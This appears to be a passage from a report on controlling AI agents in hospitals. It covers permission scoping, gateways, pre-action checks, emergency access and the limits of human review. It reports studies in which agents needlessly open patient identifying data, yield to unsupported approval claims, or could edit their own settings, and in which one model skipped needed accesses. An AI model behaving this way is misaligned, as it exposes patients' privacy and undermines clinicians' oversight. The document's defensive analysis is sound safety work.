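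Tallam's clinical documentation case shows how such a limit might work. A health system uses an agent to summarise records, draft notes, retrieve earlier results and prepare referral letters. The agent is connected to the health record, the imaging store and the referral network, and its connection to the health record typically allows much broader access than any one task requires. When a clinician asks for a summary of one patient's cardiology history, a policy check determines which records the task justifies and restricts the search to those before the agent retrieves anything. The system also narrows the retrieval tool's permissions while the task runs. The agent never receives other patients' records or unrelated parts of this patient's record.

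Tallam presents this as a way to meet the "minimum necessary" principle in US privacy law. But Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) point out in *Accessed, never disclosed* that HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard exempts disclosures for treatment. They treat a limit on each tool call as a stricter rule that an institution may impose on its agents. A hospital that adopts Tallam's design for treatment is therefore making a policy choice and has to weigh the clinical drawbacks.

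Hiding records from an AI agent can seriously harm a patient. Lisinopril can raise the level of lithium, a psychiatric drug, until it becomes toxic. A filter that hides all psychiatric records from the renewal agent would protect the patient's privacy but also hide the lithium prescription, which matters most to the decision. The clinic should filter by what the decision requires, so the agent would see every current drug, whichever department prescribed it, but not the psychiatrist's notes.

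*Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) gives a design example of this approach. A cardiologist's agent asks whether a patient's current medicines might interact. The software determines that the question requires the patient's known allergies and current prescriptions with doses. It then applies a policy based on the cardiologist's role and the stated purpose, which lets through seven of the ten linked facts in one hospital's record. Nobody has measured how often such a filter would remove something a clinician needed.

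Hospitals usually give staff access by role, because nobody could reset a nurse's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that AI agents can have permissions set for each task, because the task arrives as text and software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. However capable an agent is, it can't misuse a credential it was never issued. This is a strong reason to remove unnecessary access, but the agent can still misuse the access it has. The software may also misinterpret the task, especially if it uses a language model to do so.

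Telling the agent to choose the least powerful tool is a weaker protection. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of them chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases.

Lee and colleagues tested whether medical agents open identifying data they don't need. They ran 374,000 trials with five models on nine clinical tasks and 100 synthetic patient records. Some tasks required a patient's identity and others only clinical facts. The researchers planted distinctive false identifiers in the records to compare what each agent opened with what appeared in its answer.

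Three of the models opened identifying data for tasks that didn't require it. Under the strictest instructions, 48% to 93% of these needless accesses, depending on the model, left no identifier in the final answer, so a hospital that checked only the answers would have missed them. The needless access didn't clearly make the answers more complete, though the raters' scores were too inconsistent to rule out a small benefit.

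### Four places for a control

A hospital can put a limit in the model's instructions, in the agent's own code, in a gateway that all tool calls pass through, or in the target system, such as the health record. These options differ in the information available to them and in how they fail.

| Place | Information available | How a request can get past it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
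| Model instructions | The whole conversation and everything the agent has read | The model ignores or misinterprets the instruction, or other text persuades it to | The action goes ahead, often without an error message |
| Agent code | The plan, the tool calls and the history of the task | Another program calls the same tool, or the agent can change its own settings | Every agent that shares the faulty code has the same gap |
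| Gateway | Each call, its details, the agent's identity and the policy | The agent has a second route to the target or its own copy of the password | Agents stop, or act unchecked, depending on the default |
| Target system | The exact request and the current record | The agent's account has permissions that are too broad | An unsafe change takes effect, or an outage stops human users too |

Instructions let the model use context that a gateway checking only the order's fields does not have, such as a patient's message about dizziness that makes a routine renewal unwise. But they work only if the model follows them. In Lee and colleagues' trials, the three models opened unneeded identifying data in 14% to 97% of cases under the weakest restriction and in 1.3% to 6.7% under the strictest. When the user claimed without evidence that someone had approved the workflow, as a busy employee could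 do in good faith, the models still opened such data in 43% to 76% of cases under the intermediate and strict instructions combined.

The other two models did better, though the researchers tested them with fewer wordings. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened identifying data unnecessarily, and GPT-5.5 stopped doing so at the two strictest levels. However, at one level Claude failed to make 15.4% of the accesses its tasks required. Stricter instructions can therefore make an agent less useful without any error appearing in the security log.

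Controls in the agent's code are more dependable because ordinary software enforces them. They can consider the whole task, for example by blocking messages to anyone outside the hospital after the agent has read a confidential note. But a hospital with agents from six suppliers has to trust six versions of the code. Some agents can also edit their own configuration files, so their limits should be stored somewhere they can't write to.

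A gateway applies one policy to all the agents behind it. Lee and colleagues tested this type of control on 5,188 calls that the model DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest instructions. When the same model reviewed the calls without seeing the patient data, it allowed 0.9% of the unnecessary calls and refused 1.25% of the necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 allowed no unnecessary calls and refused 0.57% of the necessary ones. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no errors.

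These figures are a best case, because the researchers gave every reviewer the same definition of necessity that they had used to label the tasks, and the fixed rule used the labels themselves. A hospital would have to write its own definition and would sometimes get it wrong. The result still supports using a fixed rule where the software already knows the task, as it does for a renewal request, and keeping model-based review for free-text requests.

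The gateway protects the health record only if the agent can't reach the record any other way. The hospital should therefore keep the record's password in the gateway and block the agent's other network connections. The record system should also set its own limits on the agent's account. If the gateway wrongly allows an order without a clinician's approval, the ordering system can still reject it.

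Checking calls one at a time also misses cases where a series of permitted actions has a combined effect that nobody intended. A clinic might allow each of 300 weekend renewals without intending all of them to go through unreviewed. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting such cumulative effects as one of the main unsolved problems. A gateway can at least count orders if it keeps a history of calls.

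### The pre-action check

A pre-action check is a control outside the model that allows, blocks or holds each proposed action before it takes effect. When the renewal agent asks to send order P-2, the check could work as follows:

1. **Identify.** Confirm the agent's identity and its delegation. If the signature is false, the permission has expired or the grant covers a different patient, block the request.
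2. **Look up the policy.** Find the current rules for this type of action and get the facts they require from the original source. The potassium result should come from the laboratory record, because the agent may have copied it wrongly.
3. **Allow, block or hold.** Block what the agent may never do, such as prescribe an opioid. Hold the order for a clinician if the potassium is above 5.0, a required fact is missing or nobody has approved P-2. Allow it if every rule passes.
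4. **Record.** Save the request, the version of the rules, the facts and the decision before releasing the order, then add the result.

The check has to compare each field of the order with the proposal the clinician approved. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for 20 mg and send an order for 40 mg because of an error in the last step. The check should also run immediately before the order is sent. If the clinician approved the renewal at 09:16 and the laboratory corrects the potassium result to 5.9 at 09:20, a check run at 09:16 is out of date by the time the order is sent at 09:25.

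If the check crashes or can't reach the laboratory record, it is usually safest to hold a new order, which engineers call failing closed. Tallam's architecture also fails closed, because no action proceeds until every relevant control has confirmed it. An outage delays renewals instead of releasing them unchecked, so the clinic needs staff who can process the held requests by hand.

Much of the protection depends on how the rules are worded. If the clinic requires approval for "new prescriptions", an agent might double an existing dose without triggering the rule, and the patient would be taking a dose the prescriber never intended. Tallam proposes basing approval on an action's effect instead of its name. The clinic would then require approval for anything that changes what a patient takes, whichever tool the agent uses. Tallam applies the same idea to customer refunds, where a rule about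 payments above a threshold should also cover several smaller credits that together exceed it.

Tallam would also let the check do things other than allow or block a request, such as modify it or reduce the agent's permissions. Modifying a request can be risky in medicine. If a clinician approves a 90-day supply and the check then cuts it to 30 days, the order no longer matches her decision and should go back to her.

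### Aegis and the cost of wrongful stops

Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, which sits between a model and its tools and checks each call before it runs. Aegis extracts the text from the call, scans it for signs of risk and applies the organisation's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It signs its records and links them in a hash chain. It works with 14 agent frameworks.

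Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before they had any effect. It also wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds a language model may need to respond. Its records usually show which program carried out an action, but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

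Nian and colleagues credit Aegis to a separate paper by Yuan and colleagues, but one of their own lead authors is also named Yuan, so the tests were probably not independent. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of what Aegis would face, its perfect score would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The set was curated, so the real uncertainty is larger. The harmless calls were operations such as database queries and file reads, so they provide little evidence of how often Aegis would stop a legitimate prescription, or whether it would catch an honest clinical mistake that looks like any other order.

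If a hospital's agents take 20,000 legitimate actions a day, Aegis would wrongly stop 240 of them, even with an error rate of only 1.2%. Reviewing these at two minutes each would take one person a full eight-hour working day. The checks themselves would add less than three minutes of computing delay in total.

The estimate of 240 wrongful stops a day is uncertain because it is based on only six errors. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 2.6%, or roughly 110 to 520 wrongful stops a day. Most of the actions the reviewer sees would also be harmless. If the agents proposed ten harmful actions a day and Aegis caught all of them, only 10 of the 250 stopped actions would be harmful. A reviewer who releases 24 harmless actions for every harmful one they block may soon start releasing actions without much thought.

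A stricter check can create much more review work. *Parallax* (2026) tested a different pre-action check on 280 attacks and 50 legitimate actions. The default settings blocked 277 of the attacks and none of the legitimate actions. The strictest settings blocked all 280 attacks but also 36% of the legitimate actions. At 20,000 actions a day, that would mean 7,200 wrongful stops and 240 hours of review. Because the test included only 50 legitimate actions, the default settings could still wrongly block several per cent of such actions in practice.

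A hospital can reduce this burden by applying different settings to different actions. It might accept many wrongful stops on orders for high-risk drugs, where each one takes two minutes of a pharmacist's time, but very few on requests to read an allergy list. Before launch, it can run the check on past actions to see which legitimate ones the check would have stopped, and whether they were concentrated among patients with unusual treatments.

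### Nine agents at a healthcare company

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes controls for nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company. The agents could run commands, handle files and contact outside services. The design has four layers:

- **Isolation.** Each agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps it from reaching other programs on the same computer.
- **A credential proxy.** A separate program holds the passwords and keys and adds them to permitted requests, so the agent never has them.
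- **Outbound limits.** Each agent can connect only to a list of approved destinations.
- **Labelled inputs.** The software marks who sent each message and labels outside content as untrusted.

Unlike the first three layers, the labels work only if the model takes them into account, and Maiti calls this layer the most brittle. The sandbox added an estimated 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed file reads by 20% to 40%. These delays had little effect on response times because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model.

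An automated audit on 11 March 2026 found four serious problems. One agent's start-up file contained 12 access credentials. On two machines, any program could read the settings file that stored the agent's credentials, and a third machine had an exposed key to a cloud service. The company fixed all four problems that day. Six of the nine machines had no problems above low severity, but some medium-severity problems on two of the others remained open. These are ordinary security lapses, but a credential proxy would address them because the agent would have no credentials to store in a file.

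The paper is weaker evidence for the complete design. It describes a 90-day deployment, but the dated events cover only 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March. Its comparison of versions lists the sandbox, the proxy and the strict outbound limits under the system the company was still migrating to. The only control the paper explicitly attributes to all nine agents is a set of written rules for the model, which belongs to the brittle fourth layer. The audit therefore mostly describes the machines before they had the stronger controls.

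Maiti also compares the design with 11 incidents from an earlier study of agents, and claims coverage of all 11 in the abstract but nine in the conclusion. The detailed table lists one incident as outside the design's scope and another as helpful behaviour that needed no defence. Maiti concedes in the text that the design only partly addresses a third, which leaves eight. Maiti reasons about which control should help, but didn't repeat the incidents to see whether it did. The paper also doesn't report how many legitimate actions the controls blocked.

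Maiti is an executive at the health software company Commure and the founder of a technology firm, so this is a vendor's account of its own work. It describes the roles of agents that did research and development, operations and security auditing, and gives no results from agents that treated patients.

The auditor in this deployment was itself an AI agent, with access to all nine machines. The company kept a log of the auditor's actions that the auditor could not alter. But Maiti acknowledges that anyone who took control of the auditor would gain access to the whole fleet, and suggests separating the program that finds problems from the one that fixes them. A hospital could go further and use ordinary scanning software, because finding a password in a file doesn't require a language model.

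### Published designs for hospitals

*From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, 2026) proposes a shared platform for all of a hospital's AI. It argues that departments now buy separate tools, each with its own data connections, access rules and logs. In the proposed design, one layer coordinates agents, another manages policy and a third controls access to data. The policy layer turns legal and hospital requirements into rules that software can apply, so a triage tool and a billing agent would follow the same rules.

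This would make it easier to find out which AI systems a hospital has and to change a rule everywhere at once, but one badly written rule would also affect every department. Dhar and colleagues built a prototype and report shorter task times and less paperwork in simulations on synthetic data. All three work for Instil-IT, the technology company behind the design.

FastOMOP, the open-source system for querying hospital data, does much less, and the evidence for it is better. Its checks run in a separate process from its agents, at the point where a query would reach the database. They permit only listed operations, always block certain dangerous ones and apply the institution's own data rules. The agent that writes queries has two tools, one that describes the database and one that runs read-only queries on approved tables. Even if the agent's reasoning goes wrong, its justification for a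 query can't change how the rules are applied, because the checks don't interpret it.

Moeller-Grell and colleagues tested FastOMOP on three datasets, including one from an NHS trust with over two million patients. The system's checks blocked 20 hostile requests, and it declined all 20 questions that the data couldn't answer. The researchers wrote the hostile requests themselves and acknowledge that they would need much larger tests to establish how robust the checks are. Accuracy fell to 40% on questions that combined three or more medical concepts, where a query can be permissible and still count the wrong patients.

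| Design | Main controls | Evidence | Tested in patient care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallam's five-plane architecture | One policy decision, enforced across network, identity, device and data systems | Tests of the policy software; no deployed system | No |
| Dhar and colleagues' hospital platform | Shared policy and data layers | Prototype with synthetic data | No |
| FastOMOP | Fixed checks between agents and the database | Synthetic and real records, including NHS data | No; research queries only |
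| Maiti's four layers | Isolation, credential proxy, outbound limits, labelled inputs | Self-reported deployment, partly unfinished | No clinical results reported |

FastOMOP is the closest to clinical care because it ran on real patient records. But a researcher who gets a wrong count from it has time to check, whereas a mistake by an agent that renews prescriptions can reach a patient the same day. FastOMOP is also read-only, so it avoids the hardest cases, in which the agent must change something. A hospital could reasonably copy its separate checker, but would have to test any control over prescribing from scratch.

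### Emergency access

A control that blocks a request can also cause harm. Suppose an unconscious man arrives at an emergency department with a dangerously slow heartbeat, and the doctor asks the hospital's agent to list his medicines. The agent is allowed to open only the charts of patients assigned to her, and the front desk hasn't registered him yet, so the control blocks the request. His chart lists lisinopril and a potassium supplement, a combination that would immediately suggest high potassium to the doctor.

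Small error rates can matter here because one summary may require several tool calls. In Lee and colleagues' test, the less accurate reviewer wrongly refused 1.25% of necessary calls. At that rate, a summary that requires eight calls has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9875⁸) of at least one wrongful refusal, assuming the errors are independent. At a rate of 0.57%, the chance is about 4.5%. These figures only illustrate how errors accumulate, because the rates come from synthetic records and the study did not measure harm to patients.

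Hospitals already make emergency exceptions to the limits on what human staff can see. The HIPAA Security Rule requires a procedure for obtaining necessary patient data in an emergency, and many record systems let a clinician override the normal limits by giving a reason. Staff call this "breaking the glass". It accepts some risk to privacy because a delay could kill someone, and relies on later review to deter abuse.

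An AI agent should not be able to invoke emergency ("break-the-glass") access on its own judgement. The models in Lee and colleagues' study often opened data after an unsupported claim of approval, and a claim of emergency could convince an agent just as easily. The doctor should declare the emergency under her own identity by pressing one button and choosing a reason from a short list. The system can then give the agent a new delegation that names her, covers this patient, allows only reading and expires after a short period, such as an hour. If the record system can't yet match the patient to a chart, she should choose the chart herself, because a medicine list from the wrong patient could be worse than having no list.

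An AI agent that has emergency permission to read a patient's records need not also have permission to act on them. If the agent misreads the patient's information, the doctor can still check it against the chart, but if the agent automatically orders the wrong drug, the patient might receive it before anyone notices. The doctor can place urgent orders through the normal ordering system, which should work without the agent or its gateway.

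The same distinction helps the hospital choose what happens during an outage. If the policy service fails, the gateway can hold new orders from agents but use a recent copy of the rules to let them read allergies and current medicines for patients already in the emergency department. It should mark these reads for later review. Because this exposes some data without a full check, the hospital has to decide in advance which records justify it, and a clinician as well as a security officer should make that decision.

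Someone also has to monitor how often staff use the override. If doctors use it twenty times a night, the reviewer can't examine each case properly, and real abuse becomes hard to spot. Frequent use may simply mean that the ordinary rules don't fit the work. In this department, the hospital could let doctors open the charts of patients who have arrived but aren't registered yet. The hospital should also count the requests that the check refused and nobody overrode, and look up what happened to those patients, because a doctor who gives up on the agent may treat the patient without the information and never complain.

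## Human approval and what it can catch

Pre-action checks hold doubtful orders for a person to review, and many clinics will want a clinician to approve routine orders as well. The protection this adds depends on how carefully she reviews each order. Clicking "approve" without reading an order puts her name on it without making it any safer.

### What turns a click into an approval

Whoever approves a decision needs the authority to make it. A receptionist can press the same button as a clinician, but she has no right to prescribe, so the software should not release an order on her approval. The clinician also needs to understand both the drug and the agent. She may know that lisinopril can raise potassium but not that this agent sometimes retrieves last year's result.

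A clinician needs enough time to check each renewal. Reviewing the potassium result and its date, the dose and the patient's other medicines might take two minutes, so 400 renewals a day would take more than 13 hours.

She needs to see the evidence behind the agent's summary. If the screen shows only "potassium normal", she has nothing to compare it with. It should also show the value and date from the laboratory record, with quick access to the notes. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* that verification must be independent of how fluent or confident the system sounds. Asking the agent to check itself is a poor substitute. They cite a test of ten language models in which asking "Are you sure?" lowered diagnostic accuracy, because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than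 wrong answers to right ones.

She also needs the power to refuse. If refusing means filling in a form and phoning the patient, while approving takes one click, a tired clinician will tend to approve. A refused request needs a named person to deal with it, so it doesn't end up in an unattended queue. The clinic also needs a record of what the screen showed, which the medical director in the earlier case did not have.

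The clinic, rather than the individual clinician, controls most of these conditions. Di Palma and colleagues make the same point about time and information, which the organisation has to provide for oversight to be meaningful. Their framework is based on a reading of 21 sources and nobody has tested it in practice, but this part seems clear without testing.

### Sorting actions by risk

No clinic has time to review everything an agent does with equal care, so designers sort actions by severity (how much harm a wrong action could do), confidence (how sure the system is) and reversibility (whether anyone can undo it). Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, use all three, along with the type of action, to sort what agents do when helping financial firms' security teams. The last column below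 adapts their three tiers to the clinic.

| Tier | Security team's actions | What has to happen first | Possible equivalent in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looking up threats, sorting alerts, writing summaries | Nothing; the agent goes ahead | Finding the latest potassium result |
| 2 | Medium-impact actions, reversible steps to contain a threat, draft notices to regulators | An analyst countersigns | Renewing at the same dose when every check passes |
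| 3 | Actions that are severe, hard to reverse, legally binding or felt by customers | A named person approves explicitly and records a justification | Renewing despite a potassium above 5.0 |

In one example, an agent examines an email that asks for a transfer of €184,000 and seems to impersonate a client. The agent rates the finding as medium severity with a confidence of 0.71 and recommends holding the payment and drafting a notice to the regulator. Both steps are reversible, so the case goes to tier 2 and waits for an analyst.

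The scheme doesn't fit medicine exactly. Read literally, it would put every renewal in tier 3, because a renewal affects a patient and can't be undone once the patient has taken the drug. But if tier 3's written reasons were required for routine renewals, approvers would soon write only "OK", so tier 2 is a reasonable compromise for these cases. The clinic can still cancel an order until the pharmacy dispenses it.

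A more serious problem is that the main agent chooses the review tier for its own actions. If it misreads a potassium of 5.9 as 4.4, it will also classify the renewal as routine, so the same mistake makes the order dangerous and lowers the level of review. The confidence score offers little protection, because the agent may give a wrong reading as high a score as a correct one.

Fatouros and colleagues have not yet tested the design. In their plan, routing passes if it scores at least 0.9 on macro-F1, a measure that averages accuracy across the tiers. An agent could pass and still be dangerous. If the test contained 100 actions from each tier and the agent's only errors were putting 25 tier 3 actions in tier 1, it would score about 0.92, although a quarter of the riskiest actions would go ahead without anyone's approval.

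A clinic can avoid this by having the pre-action check set the tier, and letting the agent raise it but never lower it.

### Counting the errors that pass

A simple model shows how much depends on the reviewer:

errors that pass = proposals × AI error rate × (1 − share caught)

If the agent makes 1,000 proposals and 2% are wrong, there are 20 errors. Reviewers who catch 80% of them let 4 through, and reviewers who catch 30% let 14 through.

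The share of errors a reviewer catches depends on the kind of error as well as on the reviewer. The clinic's fixed rules already stop any renewal with a recorded potassium above 5.0, so the errors that reach the clinician are the ones the rules missed, such as a renewal that overlooks a salt substitute mentioned in an old note. These are harder to spot, so a reviewer who would catch 80% of all errors may catch far fewer of these. Adding a good automatic check can therefore make human review look worse even as patients become safer.

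The model leaves out sound proposals that the reviewer wrongly refuses. If she refuses 1% of the 980 sound ones, about ten patients wait for tablets they should have had. The model also treats all errors alike, though a 90-day supply in place of a 30-day one matters much less than a missed drug interaction.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

In many experiments, clinicians have received wrong advice from an AI system, or from what they believed was one. Most of these experiments found automation bias, though its size varied enormously.

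*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

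Training in AI does not remove the problem either. The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got error-free advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of this gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the effect of bad advice.

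Approving a draft resembles the renewal task more than diagnosis does. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 study in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. One draft treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug, and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to flag it. Afterwards, 75% of the doctors said the drafts were safe to use. PcMED Project's summary of the same study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. If the model used that share, about 13 of the clinic's 20 errors would get past review.

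The way a system presents its advice may also matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomised 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The study used errors that GPT-4 actually made. When its diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a single answer with a few lines of text gave the same diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether those lines were also wrong. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so in 30% of cases. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave the top one in 63% to 80%. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses.

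This comparison used only 20 cases. The model got between four and seven of them wrong, depending on the format, so radiologists in different groups did not always face the same errors. When the researchers kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning format no longer had a significant advantage. Clinics should be wary of ranked lists, but the study is too small to show that written reasoning makes review safe.

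A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion was not necessarily misled by it, because a difficult case can lead the doctor and the model to the same mistake. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 consultations that thirteen family doctors in Spain held with simulated patients. The doctors could see an AI assistant's suggestions in some consultations, while in the others it ran unseen in the background. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases where the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% where the doctor couldn't. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, and one of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. Even so, judging by these figures, a raw rate of agreement can greatly overstate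 automation bias.

More encouragingly, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes. But a doctor checking a note they dictated already knows what they said, while the clinician approving a renewal for a patient she has never met has no memory to check it against. The missing salt substitute is also an omission, a type of error that may be especially hard to find, according to the same paper, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

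A trial in ordinary care also did not find doctors copying an AI system. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely tell the two groups apart. But the analysis looked for general changes in the notes, so it probably would not have shown a few serious errors caused by following the chatbot.

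In most of the experiments with planted errors, between a fifth and a half of the advice was wrong. A good renewal agent would make errors much less often, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed this in a working breast-screening service in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. So if the clinic's supplier halves the agent's error rate, the number of errors that reach patients may fall by less than half, because the clinician has less reason to expect an error.

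### Alerts, drafts and approval rates

For decades, doctors have clicked past warnings from prescribing software, such as an alert that a new drug might interact with an existing one. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2018) found that staff at a large US hospital overrode about 73% of such alerts, and that about 60% of those overrides were judged appropriate. By that judgment, staff rightly dismissed about 44 of every 100 alerts and wrongly dismissed about 29. Override rates differ greatly between hospitals and types of alert. They ranged from 46% to 96% in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review by Poly and colleagues.

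These figures are evidence against human review, but the fault is partly in the alerts. A doctor who sees many pointless warnings reasonably learns to expect another one. Similarly, a reviewer learns to expect sound proposals when 98% of those in the approval queue are sound.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients. This doesn't show that the same people would be strict about an agent's requests. Ignoring a draft or overriding an alert takes little effort, but on an approval screen the easiest choice is to approve.

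Direct data on agents' requests for permission come mainly from programming. The AI developer Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. However, an approval rate is of very little use without an error rate. In the renewal example, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors approve 984 of the 1,000 proposals, and reviewers who catch 30% approve 994. The first group lets 4 errors through and the second lets 14, yet their approval rates differ by just one percentage point. A regulator who wants to know whether approval works should ask for the share of known errors that reviewers caught.

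### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The time spent on each case can reveal more. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation into a large US health insurer. Cigna's software checked whether each claim was for a test or procedure that the company considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

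Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the process used simple sorting technology and no AI, sped up payment for routine tests, and did not deny anyone care because the review happened after treatment. The last point is narrowly true, but a patient can still get a bill for a test they thought was covered.

The doctors had the authority to deny claims and were presumably competent to judge them, but they had almost no time and, according to ProPublica, did not look at the evidence. Their signatures met a requirement for medical review, though the batch process involved little actual review. The problem is much the same whether or not the sorting software counts as AI.

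Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed professional, not AI alone, to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. The law doesn't set a minimum review time, so an insurer could still try to comply by having a professional click through denials very quickly.

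### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can point to the person who has the final say to justify an algorithm it could not otherwise defend, and when something goes wrong, blame may fall on that person instead of on those who chose the system.

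Even a poor reviewer catches some errors. In the renewal example, a clinician who finds only 30% of the errors still stops six of the 20, and it would be odd to remove her just because she is imperfect. In the error model, her review does harm only if the clinic relies on it to accept a worse agent. Suppose the clinic would never let an agent with a 4% error rate act alone, but accepts it because she approves every order. If she catches 30% of the errors, 28 pass, whereas an agent with a 2% error rate and no reviewer would have let through 20 from the same number of orders.

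Green's first claim is too strong as a general rule. Human review worked well for dictated notes, and the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study rejected most of the wrong answers when they saw a single diagnosis. People can catch errors when they know the case themselves and can see the evidence. His second claim is better supported, because most oversight rules, including Article 14 of the AI Act, don't require an organisation to show that its reviewers catch errors.

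Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have a chance to review both before the agency adopted the algorithm. A clinic could apply the same idea without any new law. It would decide how many missed errors it could accept, measure the agent's error rate and the reviewers' catch rate in a rehearsal, and go ahead only if the errors that got past the reviewers were below that limit.

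### Ways to make review work better

A popular proposal is to have clinicians decide before they see the AI's advice, so that it can't steer their first judgement. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 70 US doctors. Those who judged first and then consulted the AI scored 82% on written cases, while those who could consult it from the start scored 85%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who had the AI from the start did significantly better. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored about 90%, so the trial mainly measured how well doctors used good advice and does not show how well an independent first judgement protects against bad advice.

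Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found in *Who Goes First?* that veterinary radiologists who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. Judging first may make reviewers less willing to change their minds without making them better at spotting the AI's errors. It may still be worthwhile for the rare high-risk renewal, but doing it for all 1,000 would use up most of the time the agent saves.

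Everett and colleagues also found that a doctor's answers can influence the AI's. The AI had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. When its input included the doctor's answers, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in its "independent" list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the input left them out. If a clinic wants two separate opinions, it has to keep the clinician's answer out of the model's input until the model has produced its own.

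There is better direct evidence for warning reviewers about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues in which 72 doctors with AI training reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

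The result is promising because the light directs attention to the cases that need it. But half of the recommendations were wrong, so a red light was usually worth heeding. Suppose a similar light flagged 80% of the clinic's errors and 10% of its sound proposals. It would flag 16 errors and 98 sound proposals, so about six in seven red lights would be false alarms. The clinician may also look less closely at a proposal with a green light, which is dangerous if the three other models share the agent's mistake.

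Seeded errors are fake proposals that the clinic plants in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. For a renewal, the clinic might create a fictitious patient whose notes mention a salt substitute, and have the software stop the order if the clinician approves it. Evans and colleagues showed that researchers can do this in a working service without adding enough positive cases to change the reviewers' task. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. They would then miss between two and seven of the 20 real errors, provided that the seeded errors resemble the real ones.

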